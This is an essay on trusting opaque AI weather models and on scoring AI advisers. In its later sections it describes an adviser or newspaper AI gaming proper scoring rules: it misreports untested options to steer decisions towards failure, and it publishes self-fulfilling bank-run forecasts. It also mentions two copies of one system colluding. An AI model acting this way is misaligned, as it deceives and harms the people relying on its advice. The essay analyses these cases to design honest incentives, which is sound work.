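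James Franklin, who compiled the seasonal figures, and Wallace Hogsett, who founded HurriLab, are former hurricane centre officials and co-authors of the DeepMind paper, so the scorers were not entirely outsiders either. That is no reason to think the figures are wrong, but a separate check is useful. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared the ensembles for storms around the world in 2025. DeepMind's ensemble gave the storm's actual location a higher probability than ECMWF's physical ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. They had to leave out 12 others, mostly because too few runs contained a recognizable storm. The DeepMind ensemble still underestimated peak winds and had calibration errors.

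ECMWF's machine-learning model was much worse at forecasting storm strength. In 2025 its errors were larger than those of a simple climatology, according to Lowry. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained a second program on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict the first one's errors. On the 2025 storms, which they had left out of the training, the correction reduced the average bias in wind speed from almost −29 knots to about −2. For storms that strengthened very rapidly, the typical error fell from around 70 knots to 23. To make this correction, they needed to know which way the original network tended to err, but they didn't need to understand the network. At the time, the correction was still a prototype and applied only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble that professional forecasters prefer.

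### Records, and storms stronger than any in the training data

One might expect a model that learns from past weather to fail when the weather does something new. Zhang and colleagues tested this on record-breaking heat, cold and wind across the globe. According to the summary of their result in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), the machine-learning models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, especially for heat, and ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast did better.

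Wessel and colleagues think the comparison was unfair. The machine-learning models in that test each gave a single forecast and were trained to minimize squared error, so their forecasts tended towards the average of the possible outcomes, like the forecast of 40 knots. The physical model forecast one possible course of the weather, which may be more extreme than the average. This is another case of the forecaster's dilemma, because selecting only record-breaking occasions favours whichever forecast tends to be higher.

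They therefore compared whole ensembles over land for every day of 2022, including the days without records. A record was a temperature higher than any recorded in 1979–2017 for the same place, month and hour. The table shows results for forecasts three days ahead, except in the last column, which covers lead times up to five days.

| Ensemble | Skill on records, relative to the raw physical ensemble (Brier score) | Records observed for each one forecast | Records hotter than every run |
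|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 (Google DeepMind) | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| GenCast (Google DeepMind) | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| ECMWF physical, with statistical correction | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| ECMWF physical, raw | 0 | 1.48 | 39–45% |

The raw physical ensemble completely missed about four in ten records. For London on 19 July 2022, the day Britain passed 40°C, all its runs from three and a half days earlier were too cool. The statistical correction eliminated most of the misses but predicted too many records.

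This seems to answer Zhang and colleagues about the quality of the best models, but their concern still holds for someone who acts on a single smoothed forecast, which really will be too mild. The evidence also covers only one year and one kind of extreme. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, predicted typhoon tracks better than physical models overall from 2020 to 2024 but did worse on rare tracks that turned sharply. That study also chose its cases by their outcomes, so it may have the same problem.

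A local record is not necessarily new to the model, either. Heat that London has never had in July may be ordinary in Madrid, and the training data include Madrid. Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test, which Mukunda describes in *AI isn't built for the black swan era of bad weather*. They removed all Category 3, 4 and 5 tropical cyclones from four decades of data and trained a model called FourCastNet on the rest. When they gave it the conditions that had preceded Category 5 storms, it always predicted a Category 2.

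Sun and colleagues also found that the model trained without strong storms scored about as well on global weather as one trained on the full data, so its usual verification scores did not reveal the defect. But when they removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still predict them there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. This is consistent with the good results on local heat records. The danger is greatest for weather that appears nowhere in the training data, which the 2026 results do not test.

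### Do the models behave like an atmosphere?

Scores measure whether the forecasts come true, but researchers have also checked whether the models respond to disturbances in physically realistic ways. Hakim and Masanam (2024), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested Pangu-Weather in experiments quite unlike its training data. When they added a steady heat source in the tropics, waves spread from it in the pattern that theory predicts. An area of low pressure in the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane if it was deep enough, but not if they first removed all the moisture from the air. They concluded that the model had encoded realistic physics.

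Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that small disturbances in machine-learning weather models grow unrealistically slowly, at a rate that does not depend on their size. In the real atmosphere and in physical models, a minute disturbance grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two, and it grows faster the smaller it is, which is the butterfly effect in the strict sense. Large disturbances grow in machine-learning models much as they do in physical models, which is probably why the forecasts do not suffer.

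Researchers also trained models to predict the past by reversing the order of the training pairs. Friction and mixing erase detail, so a physical model run backwards has to recreate it, and its errors grow rapidly. A machine-learning model reconstructed earlier weather with useful skill up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for the same kind of model running forwards. Taken literally, this result would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

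Their explanation is that reanalysis data leave out the smallest and fastest motions. A network can learn how those motions usually affect the large-scale weather without simulating them, and so avoids the errors that grow from them. In a simple set of equations with large and small scales, models trained on both behaved much more like the true system but had errors about seven times as large. The published versions of Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. Its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days with a 24-hour step but only 2.0 days with a one-hour step, even though small disturbances grew more realistically with the shorter step. The one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, so accumulated small errors may explain part of that drop.

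If the explanation is right, someone who had insisted on a realistic butterfly effect before trusting a model would have chosen the model with worse forecasts. An unrealistic butterfly effect could still be a serious fault for other purposes, such as estimating how far ahead anyone could ever predict the weather.

### What forecasters feared

In *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*, McGovern reports interviews with 29 US National Weather Service forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023. The interviews were about prototype machine-learning guidance for severe storms and coastal fog, not global models. The forecasters were generally open to the guidance, but they worried that it would miss rare or extreme events because it had so few to learn from. They also feared that people would rely on it in conditions it wasn't trained on, that some colleagues would find it too opaque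 to use with confidence, and that it might push forecasters out of the process.

Sun and colleagues' experiment supports the fear about rare events. Opinions on opacity differed. Some forecasters cared little about how developers had built a product and mainly wanted to know how well it verified and whether it helped them do their job. They came to trust new guidance gradually, by reading about it, then trying it away from live forecasting, and then watching it in real time.

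In a five-week trial in 2024, participants rated seven-day forecasts from three machine-learning models and the American physical model, and their ratings did not always agree with the objective scores. They rated the physical model best on 11 of 20 days, more often than it scored best objectively. McGovern suggests they probably liked its more realistic detail. A smooth map can be more accurate but still look wrong to someone who has spent years reading weather maps.

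### What still depends on physics

ECMWF's machine-learning model starts each forecast from the analysis that the physical system produces. When ECMWF prepared a major upgrade to that system, the new analysis was meant to be better, but it differed from what the machine-learning model had trained on. According to ECMWF, the model's errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20% in tests. Developers fixed this by training the second version on some months of the new analysis, though a small loss remained in the Arctic, where they had little winter data. Users could not have foreseen the problem from the first version's good record, because the network had not changed, so they needed to know that it depended on the physical system's analysis.

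Developers also impose some physics on the models directly. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) says that such models are prone to impossible results, like negative rainfall. ECMWF now builds limits into its model to prevent them. In the second version, it also corrected the pattern of rising and sinking air in the tropics. This did not directly improve the scores, so ECMWF would have had little reason to do it if it cared only about its record.

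Mukunda writes that weather services are starting to retire their physical models, but he names none that has. ECMWF upgraded its physical model on the same day as its machine-learning one, and its director-general, Florian Pappenberger, wrote that the aim is not to replace physical modelling. The upgrade ended a separate high-resolution physical forecast, but only because it duplicated one of the ensemble's runs. The American physical ensemble was still running beside its machine-learning counterpart during Isaias. The pressure to economize will grow if the cheaper forecasts keep outperforming the physical ones. ECMWF is also developing models that forecast directly from observations, which could eventually remove the need for a physical analysis as well.

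So far, weather services have accepted the central calculation largely on its record, after retrospective tests and parallel trials, and the hurricane centre did so very quickly. In that sense they have relied on it without understanding it, and this has worked. But forecasters can read the output as ordinary winds and pressures, compare it each day with a physical model, and overrule it. *Developing trustworthy AI for weather and climate* (McGovern, Tissot and Bostrom, 2024) likewise treats documented performance and long experience as sources of trust, alongside explanations of what a model has learned.

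Knowing how people built a model has proved more useful than knowing how it reaches a forecast. A forecaster who knows that a model's training data included no hurricane stronger than Category 2 has good reason to doubt its forecast of a Category 5, even if its average scores are excellent and she cannot follow any of its calculations.

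## When a track record justifies reliance

Weather services accepted machine-learning models largely because of their forecast scores, and this has mostly worked. That doesn't prove the decision was justified, since bad decisions sometimes turn out well. Philosophers have argued at length about whether past success can justify relying on something nobody understands, and their objections help to show what kind of track record would be enough.

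### Processes that are usually right

Reliabilism is the view that a person has good grounds for a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who developed the view, compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If today's good cup came from that machine rather than by luck from a bad one, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good too. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

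Durán and Formanek apply this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. In their version, computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even though nobody could follow all its steps. Unlike Goldman's theory, theirs also requires that researchers who cite a check as evidence of a simulation's reliability have reasons for thinking the check is sound. On this account, people who publish Brier scores for weather forecasts must be able to defend that measure, even though the public can rely on the forecasts without having heard of it.

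Durán and Formanek base reliability on more than past results. They list four sources: tests of the program against its mathematics and against observations, agreement among models with different structures, the history of the techniques involved, and expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself. Weather forecasts have support from all four. Meteorologists' "verification" is part of the first source, where Durán and Formanek call it "validation".

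For probability forecasts, "usually right" has to mean something like calibrated and skillful over many days, and someone has to decide which days and forecasts to group together. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing that group the generality problem. For example, the Weather Channel's rain forecasts had clear skill one day ahead but did worse than climatology nine days ahead, so an average over all of them would have misled users about both lead times.

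Medicine offers a precedent for relying on results without an explanation. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, works is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. In the 1980s they gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths, until a trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. London concludes that careful testing of accuracy should often count for more than explanation. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (2025), accept that medical AI is often very reliable, but argue that using it undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high.

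In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman considered how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree. A layperson cannot check an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but can look up on the day and see whether it happens. Anyone can assess such a claim afterwards, even if only experts could assess it in advance. Finley's tornado forecasts show that the layperson also needs some idea of how often a person with no expertise would have been right.

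### Why past success may not be enough

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that past success alone cannot justify reliance on deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered networks. He argues that deep learning's overall record is insufficient because nobody knows how many failed models researchers have discarded. An individual model's record usually comes from data that its developers held back from training, and many networks can do equally well on such data but behave differently in use. Where unusual cases are common but vary endlessly, the test data will contain only some of them. Since nobody can read the rules that a network has learned, nobody can predict which networks will fail.

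The model that Sun and colleagues trained on data without strong hurricanes fits this argument closely, because its global scores did not show what it had missed.

A live weather record is better evidence than the test that Duede describes, though, because services score the model on the same forecasts that people use. They would soon notice if a network did well in testing but badly in use. The objection still applies to weather that the live record has not yet included. I think this limits what the record supports but is not a reason to ignore it.

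Duede accepts some unexplained instruments. Astronomers used telescopes before they understood refraction, and alchemists used litmus without knowing about pH. He thinks this was reasonable because a physical process connected the instrument to the world, and people could find its limits by testing it. A simulation has no such connection, but people know the principles behind it and could in theory do the calculations by hand. A trained network has neither advantage. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on networks, and he sees promise in studying them experimentally, much as Hakim and Masanam did when they added heat to the tropics in Pangu-Weather.

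Humphreys, whose account of opacity began much of this debate, later raised a different problem for reliabilism. He argues that a single error, if serious enough, should end our confidence even though it hardly changes a long record of success. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity value was too large for the space the program had set aside for it.

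Durán replies that people should first find out whether the error was a fluke. If the program makes the same serious mistake when they run it again under similar conditions, the fault is probably systematic, and they should look for grounds of confidence that were inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, a face recognition system might have an excellent record that became inadequate when people began wearing masks. This advice is sensible, but people can follow it only after the rocket has been lost.

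A success rate also doesn't measure the size of the errors. If a system saves its user $1 on each of 999 occasions and costs them $2,000 on the thousandth, it is right 99.9% of the time but leaves the user $1,001 worse off.

### Who answers for an opaque result

Scientists constantly depend on work they cannot check, and many philosophers think this requires trust as well as reliance. Koskinen (2023) explains why in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*. A physicist who uses a colleague's data depends on the colleague's honesty and care, and the colleague can betray that trust. She merely relies on an instrument, since it cannot betray anyone, and she may use one she does not understand because somebody else understands it and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that no such person exists for an opaque AI system, because even its developers do not know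 everything that affects its results.

Koskinen illustrates the danger with a small printed patch of psychedelic colours that made image classifiers label the image a toaster, whatever else was in it. The patch's designers had an idea why it worked but could not be sure. She accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists actually use opaque systems, but objects that they treat trust and reliance as the same thing and say nothing about who is responsible.

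Peters (2024) answers in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that people can take responsibility for something without understanding it completely. Parents may have to answer for damage done by a three-year-old, whose brain is more complex than any AI system. Researchers do not fully understand their own thinking either, which is partly why science has peer review, replication and rules for reporting results. Developers can put similar outside checks on an AI system. After Koskinen replied, Peters argued again in *Living with Uncertainty* that developers can be responsible for processing that is opaque to them.

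The example of the parents seems to me to prove only part of what Peters needs. Making parents pay for a broken window gives them a reason to watch the child, but doesn't give the neighbours a reason to believe what the child says. The outside checks supply such a reason. *Of opaque oracles*, another reply to Koskinen, emphasizes these checks, using AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as its example. It argues that relying on an opaque system requires good empirical evidence of its reliability, and trustworthy researchers who tested it properly.

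Nobody at ECMWF can vouch for every number in its machine-learning weather model, but people there can answer for the choice of training data, how they scored the model and the decision to release it. The model's forecast for tomorrow can also be checked against tomorrow's weather, even if nobody planned a test. Protein prediction has a weaker check in this respect. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, notes that researchers mostly take AlphaFold's predictions at face value and use them in further modelling, with experiments coming much later.

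### What people with power owe

Accountability for accuracy may not be enough. Suppose an AI system refuses a woman a loan, and its record shows that it is nearly always right about who will repay. Because the record only measures how well the system does on average, she can't use it to find out whether the system confused her with someone else, or what she could change before she applies again.

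*The Right to Explanation* (Kate Vredenburgh, 2022) bases a right to explanation on a need it calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know how institutions make decisions about them so that they can plan around the rules and object when something has gone wrong. American law already recognizes this need in lending. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) mentions that lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit.

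Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), starts from the community instead of the individual. He argues that those who govern others owe the public an explanation, so that the public can judge whether they are using their power legitimately and have the authority to use it. Good results don't settle either question, since a usurper might run the water supply better than the elected council did.

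Neither argument gives people much reason to demand that a forecaster explain tomorrow's rain, because a forecaster who announces a 70% chance has not decided anything for them. An official who orders an evacuation does decide for residents, but she can give her reasons without understanding the weather model. She can cite the forecast, the size of the hurricane centre's past errors and the number of people living near the shore. A track record can therefore be part of a reason that residents can assess, but it is not enough if they want to know why she put one neighbourhood's safety ahead of another's.

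A duty to give reasons also assumes that someone can give them. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, show how explanation could fail even between two honest people who want it to succeed. In their model, the explainer knows N concepts and shares K of them with the listener, but does not know which. She has to find a shared concept from which to build the explanation, and trying them one at a time takes

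N / (K + 1)

attempts on average. With 1,000 concepts and 99 shared, that is 10 attempts. With 9 shared it is 100, and each failure suggests that the overlap is smaller than she had hoped, so at some point it becomes reasonable to give up. For the same overlap, an explainer who knows more takes longer.

The result depends on the explainer not knowing what the listener knows, and a very capable AI system might be good at working that out. Truong and colleagues regard trust as an inferior substitute for explanation, because people who merely accept a result cannot adapt it to new circumstances. They also warn that language models can produce persuasive but false explanations, which can lead people to ask for fewer explanations later.

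### What people choose when they can't have both

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked 2,475 people in seven studies how much they cared about explanations. In one study, 170 participants rated the importance of explanation for 20 uses of AI, from medical treatment to organizing photographs, and the median rating was 4 out of 5. The median was the same whether the AI only made recommendations or decided on someone's behalf, though a study this small could have missed a modest difference.

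The researchers then made people choose on a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The midpoint was 0, and negative numbers meant a preference for accuracy. The average was −0.36 among 112 people and −0.32 in a larger study of 1,344. People leaned further towards accuracy when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, although these effects were extremely small in the larger study. These were the same situations in which people had said that explanations mattered most.

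The lean towards accuracy was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is surprising because an AI that is "not at all accurate" would be useless however well it explained itself. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may also have favoured accuracy, because the instructions defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes.

The study by van der Veer and colleagues gave people much longer to think. In February 2019 two citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each spent five days hearing from experts and discussing four uses of AI. The 36 jurors then voted for one of three systems in each case:

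| Use | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 (86%) |
| Matching donated kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 (92%) |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 (22%) |

In the stroke and kidney cases, jurors thought that accuracy would save lives and that an explanation could come later. In hiring, they saw less need for accuracy because there might be no single best candidate, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and doubted that a machine could judge something as abstract as the potential to reoffend.

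The jurors may have accepted accuracy without explanation where "accurate" had a clear meaning, since whether a patient had a stroke is a matter of fact, while nobody can look up who deserved a job. The votes also fit Vredenburgh's argument, because a rejected applicant can do more with an explanation than an unconscious patient can. The votes don't show which reading is right, and another difference may also have mattered. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from a stroke support worker. In the other two, they heard from people who would use the system but not from people it would be used to assess.

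The choice is not always necessary, either. Peters cites evidence that simple, transparent models often match complex ones.

### Where skill can be learned and recognized

Psychologists have studied why some experts perform much better than others. James Shanteau, in *Competence in Experts* (1992), put weather forecasters among those who perform well, along with astronomers, chess masters and livestock judges. He listed stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and people who select staff among those who perform poorly. He attributed the difference mainly to the tasks. Experts do better when they face similar problems repeatedly, get feedback, and judge physical things instead of human behaviour.

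Daniel Kahneman, who documented errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who admired the intuitions of firefighters, had long held opposing views of expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves confidence when the environment contains regular patterns and the expert has had a good chance to learn them through practice with prompt, clear feedback. Anaesthetists get this feedback quickly, while radiologists may never find out whether they were right. An expert's own feeling of confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is correct.

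In one story, a doctor in the early twentieth century seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

Shanteau, Kahneman and Klein asked where an expert can acquire skill. An outsider needs much the same conditions to recognize that skill, because the feedback that teaches the expert also lets the outsider check the expert's record. But a machine might acquire skill from data that no outsider has seen, in a field where nobody can check its answers. It would deserve reliance in some sense, but nobody could know that it did.

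### Eight conditions, and how well weather meets them

A track record can stand in for understanding under certain conditions, which can be drawn from these arguments and from the ways forecasters have gained undeserved scores. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

1. *There are many cases.* A few successes may be luck. Daily forecasts meet this condition very well, even allowing for storms that affect many stations at once.
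2. *Outcomes arrive quickly.* Otherwise people have relied on the forecaster for years before they learn of a fault, and the method may have changed by then. Tomorrow's forecast takes a day to check.
3. *Someone independent can observe the outcome.* Weather services run many of the instruments that they use for scoring, and the US hurricane centre draws its own best tracks. But rival services can compare the readings, and the public would notice a downpour on a day that the record called dry.
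4. *The event ignores the forecast.* The typhoid doctor's record was worthless because his examinations caused the disease. Rain falls or not whatever anyone has predicted.
5. *The forecaster cannot tell a test from real use.* A driver who brakes only for speed cameras will have a perfect record at the cameras. Weather services largely avoid this by scoring the same forecasts that they issue to the public.
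6. *The future resembles the past.* The physics of the atmosphere stays the same, but the climate shifts and services replace their models, which is why they run parallel trials and re-forecasts.
7. *Users can survive the errors.* Most wrong forecasts cost somebody a wet coat or an unnecessary umbrella.
8. *The user keeps the decision.* Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that even a reliable system with a clear explanation does not settle whether to trust it, because that also depends on people's goals, resources and willingness to take risks. A forecast leaves room for all of these, as it did for the market traders with their different costs.

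If errors are survivable and the user keeps the decision, a misleading track record does less harm, but the record is no better as evidence. Leaving the decision with the user also answers much of the worry about unexplained power.

Everyday rain forecasts come close to meeting all eight, but other weather forecasts do not:

| Condition | Tomorrow's rain | Tornado warnings | Seasonal outlooks |
|---|---|---|---|
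| Many cases | Yes | Nationally, but few in any one county | No, only four separate seasons a year |
| Quick outcomes | Yes | Yes | No, up to a year or more |
| Independent observation | Yes | Mostly, though some tornadoes go unseen | Yes |
| Event ignores forecast | Yes | Yes for tornadoes, no for deaths | Yes |
| Test looks like use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Future resembles past | Mostly | Mostly | Less so, as the climate warms |
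| Survivable errors | Usually | Not always | Usually, though a farmer may lose a crop |
| User keeps decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Combining counties' tornado warnings gives a much longer record than any one county has, but it can also hide differences between the counties, as it did with the two imaginary harbours. If people judge warnings by the number of deaths, a warning that sends everyone to the basement in time may later look like a false alarm.

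Seasonal outlooks have the opposite problem. A season's temperature is easy to observe, but by the time enough seasons have passed to judge the forecaster, the climate may have changed. This happened to the American outlooks of the late 1990s, which were biased even though an earlier series had been well calibrated.

Meteorologists rely more on their understanding of the weather when the track record is limited. They issue tornado warnings partly because they know what a rotating storm looks like on radar. Projections of the climate decades ahead are a more extreme case because they concern a single planet, their outcomes arrive after many of their users have died, and governments may cut emissions in response, which would change the climate being projected. Durán and Formanek accept that comparison with data provides less justification for such simulations, and that expert knowledge has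 to provide more.

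## From forecasts to decisions: outcomes that cannot be observed

Everyday rain forecasts come close to meeting all eight conditions, largely because a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains and anyone can see whether it did. Decisions are harder to check. If an AI system empties a region's reservoir in March, no one can measure what the summer would have been like for residents if the water had stayed.

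### The option nobody took

Suppose a council can afford only one scheme to end a water shortage. Repairing the leaking pipes has a 60% chance of working, and seeding the clouds has a 5% chance. An adviser knows these figures but the council does not. The council asks her for both probabilities, adopts the scheme she says is more likely to work, and gives her a Brier score for her forecast about that scheme. It cannot score her other forecast, because nobody will find out whether the other scheme would have worked.

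If she is honest, the council repairs the pipes and her expected score is

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

If she says that repairs have no chance and gives the true 5% for cloud seeding, the council seeds the clouds and her expected score is

0.05 × (0.05 − 1)² + 0.95 × (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0475

Lower is better, so she gets a much better score by steering the council towards a scheme that will almost certainly fail.

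Her record would also look sound. Over 100 decisions, about five schemes would succeed, as she had forecast, and nothing would contradict her forecasts about pipes because no council would have repaired any. Councils advised by an honest adviser would have ended about 60 shortages. Skill scores would not reveal her dishonesty, because each adviser's forecasts match the base rate in her own record, so both have a skill of zero.

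The Brier score is proper, but that protects against misreporting only if the forecast does not affect which outcome the verifier sees. The forecaster who wanted to fill a party hall could mislead her customers, but her forecast did not affect whether it rained, so a better-informed rival could have exposed her.

Othman and Sandholm pointed out this problem in 2010 while examining decision markets, an idea of the economist Robin Hanson. In these markets, people bet on how each possible decision would turn out, and the organizer cancels the bets on options not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. The last bettor agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is one-third. If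 she corrects only the solar figure, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she did not improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and she can expect to profit from her correction.

### Trying every option some of the time

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market gives people a reason to be honest about every option only if every option has some chance of being taken. An adviser has nothing to lose by lying about an option that nobody will try. There are rare exceptions when the market has only one adviser.

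Their remedy is to choose partly by lottery and divide each score by the probability of the option taken. Suppose the council adopts the adviser's preferred scheme 90% of the time and the other scheme 10% of the time. If it takes the less likely scheme, it multiplies her penalty by ten. On average, each forecast then costs her as much as if the council had been certain to test it:

| | Expected penalty for the repairs forecast | Expected penalty for the seeding forecast | Total |
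|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (60% and 5%) | 0.24 | 0.0475 | 0.2875 |
| Dishonest (0% and 5%) | 0.60 | 0.0475 | 0.6475 |

She now gets the better score by being honest. Chen and colleagues compare the council to an overworked teaching assistant who can mark only one question on each exam. Students who know that some questions are less likely to be marked will neglect them unless the assistant gives those questions more weight.

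With the lottery, the council would end about 54 or 55 shortages over 100 decisions instead of 60. It could reduce this loss by trying the less promising scheme only once in 100 decisions, but it would then have to multiply the penalty by 100 on those occasions. If cloud seeding happened to work, an honest adviser who had given it a 5% chance would receive a penalty of about 90, compared with her usual penalties of less than one. Luck in a few trials would outweigh the rest of her record. The council must also carry out whatever the lottery selects, even if it expects failure. It might accept this for cloud seeding, but it could not sensibly empty the region's main reservoir because a lottery selected that option.

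Randomized trials use the same principle, and they are probably the best way to deal with unseen alternatives. Doctors could not see how the same patients would have done without the harmful heart drugs, so the trial that found the harm compared similar groups of patients. A region with 200 water districts could test an AI delegate in a similar way, by putting it in charge of 100 districts chosen at random and leaving engineers in charge of the rest. If the delegate's districts did clearly better, residents would have good evidence that it makes good decisions, even if they didn't understand them.

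Such a trial would measure the average effect, not whether any particular decision was right. Some districts would get the worse management, and districts that share a river would affect each other's results. A trial also needs many similar cases, which are easier to find for street repairs than for dams. The region would therefore learn least about large, unusual decisions, where it might most want a superintelligent delegate.

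### Giving the adviser a share in the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid the lottery by assuming that the decision maker always follows the adviser's recommendation. They pay the adviser with shares in the outcome. Suppose a share is worth 1 if the shortage ends and 0 if it doesn't, and that its price rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the adviser buys fractions of it. If she recommends repairs, she should buy until the price reaches 0.60, for an expected profit of 0.6²/2 = 0.18. If she recommends cloud seeding, she should stop at 0.05, for an expected profit of 0.00125. She therefore expects to earn more by recommending repairs, and by stopping at 0.60 she reveals how likely she thinks they are to work.

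With only two possible outcomes, the expected value determines the whole forecast. With more than two, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any payment scheme that rewards the adviser for revealing more than the best option and its expected value will distort her recommendation. A bonus for predicting the details would give her a reason to recommend options whose details are easy to predict.

This could hide a serious risk. One plan might be certain to save £10 million, while another saves £11 million 99% of the time and loses £89 million the rest of the time. Both save £10 million on average. If shares pay in proportion to money saved, the adviser will stop buying at the same price for either plan, and she has no incentive to mention the possible loss. The region could make the shares pay much less after a disaster, but it would have to decide beforehand how bad each disaster would be.

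The shares also do not show how the summer would have gone under a different decision. They give the adviser a motive to recommend the best option, but residents still cannot check that she did.

Competition offers another way to avoid the lottery. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other, so that one gains only what another loses. The decision-maker then chooses the option with the most favourable forecast from any of them. Suppose two advisers both know the true chances, and one says that repairs cannot work. The other says 60%, the council repairs the pipes, and the first adviser expects a Brier score of 0.60, worse than her rival's 0.24. If both lie about repairs, either could gain by telling the truth. Exaggerating the chances of cloud seeding doesn't help either, because the council would then try it and the exaggeration would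 worsen the adviser's expected score.

The council needs a rival adviser who knows enough to correct a lie. There may be no such rival if one AI system is far ahead of the others. The advisers must also try to beat each other, but two copies of the same system might share an aim and settle for a draw.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even a forecast that nobody uses to choose between options can affect the outcome. In Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and readers consult it when deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is p, the actual probability becomes

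p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The two are equal at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts would be accurate if the newspaper published it. The formula also gives the expected Brier score for any forecast:

| Published chance of a bank run | Actual chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
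| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecast of 90% is as accurate as one of 10% and gets the same score, but it ruins the bank far more often. An AI gets the best score by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes one almost certain. If readers reacted more strongly, emptying the bank after any forecast above 50% and otherwise leaving their money in, a forecast of 100% would always come true and get a perfect Brier score of 0.

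Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for predictions that influence what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, finds that such effects are common and occur whenever a model makes predictions about people. Sometimes influencing the outcome is the purpose of the prediction, as when a doctor predicts a disease in time to prevent it. If the patient stays healthy as a result, the successful prediction looks like a mistake.

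Economists and sociologists noticed the difficulty long before machine learning. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) reports that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people's reactions could make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a forecast could allow for those reactions and still be calibrated. Perdomo shows that forecasters can find such forecasts efficiently, even without knowing beforehand how people will react.

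This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can pass even very detailed calibration tests by influencing outcomes, without explaining any of the variation in them. Suppose a school tells every pupil they have a 50% chance of passing an exam, and this discourages them so that only half pass. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they do not distinguish between pupils and their Brier score is 0.25. If pupils told "100%" would all work hard and pass, the school could have had a score of 0 and twice as many passes. Someone who saw only the forecasts and results would not realise that the forecasts had affected anything.

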